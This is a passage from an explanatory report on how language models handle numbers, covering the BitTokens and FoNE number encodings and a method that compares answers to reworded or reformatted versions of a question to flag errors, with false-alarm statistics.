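FoNE, an earlier design, also uses a single token for each number (plus a minus sign where needed). It stores the digits as positions on circles, similar to patterns researchers have found inside ordinary models. Adding two numbers then means adding rotations, but multiplication has no such shortcut.

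BitTokens did poorly on averages. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models only to find the mean of a list, models using BitTokens scored 0.534 on a measure of how many leading digits are right, while models that split numbers into groups of digits scored 0.976. They think the gap arises because a model that writes its answer in several tokens makes a new pass through its layers for each one, while a model using BitTokens has to finish the whole calculation in a single pass.

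The design is untested on word problems and in large models, so its effect on the failures described here is unknown. It would not help with numbers written as words unless a program first converted them to digits. It would also encode distractors as precisely as operands, so the model would still have to identify which numbers to use.

### Comparing answers to different versions

Rewording a question or reformatting its numbers without changing their values doesn't change the right answer, so differing answers can warn someone who doesn't know the right one that the model may be wrong. Atta-Duncan tested such warnings on the 1,200 sets of three answers that had shown that rewriting numbers mattered more than rewording. The method accepted an answer if at least two of the three versions produced it, and treated any disagreement as a warning.

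Of the 122 warnings from rewritten numbers, only one came when the combined answer was wrong. The other 121 were false alarms, as were all 15 warnings from reworded questions.

The label "false alarm" is slightly misleading. Suppose Mistral answers 3630 metres to the centimetre version and 36.3 metres to the other two. The vote selects 36.3, so the warning counts as false, even though someone who had asked only in centimetres would have received a wrong answer. But for someone who started with the standard form, the extra versions would mostly have added errors.

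The test included too few wrong answers to show whether the method is useful. Every unanimous answer was right, and only one of the 1,200 combined answers was wrong. The method caught that error, but one case isn't enough to estimate what share of wrong answers it would catch.

The share of useful warnings also depends on how often a system is wrong. About 10% of the right answers triggered a warning. If a less accurate system gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and the method flagged 80 of them, the same 10% rate would produce 90 false alarms from the 900 right answers. Nearly half of the warnings would be useful.

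Comparing answers looks more useful in Atta-Duncan's main experiment, which included more errors. It would have flagged 102 of Mistral's 112 wrong answers to the standard problems, because the answers to different versions disagreed or at least one was unreadable. It would also have flagged 435 right answers, so only about one warning in five would have been useful. For GPT-OSS, it would have flagged 14 of 15 errors and 55 right answers. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, since every question needs at least one extra answer and a program that can rewrite its numbers correctly.
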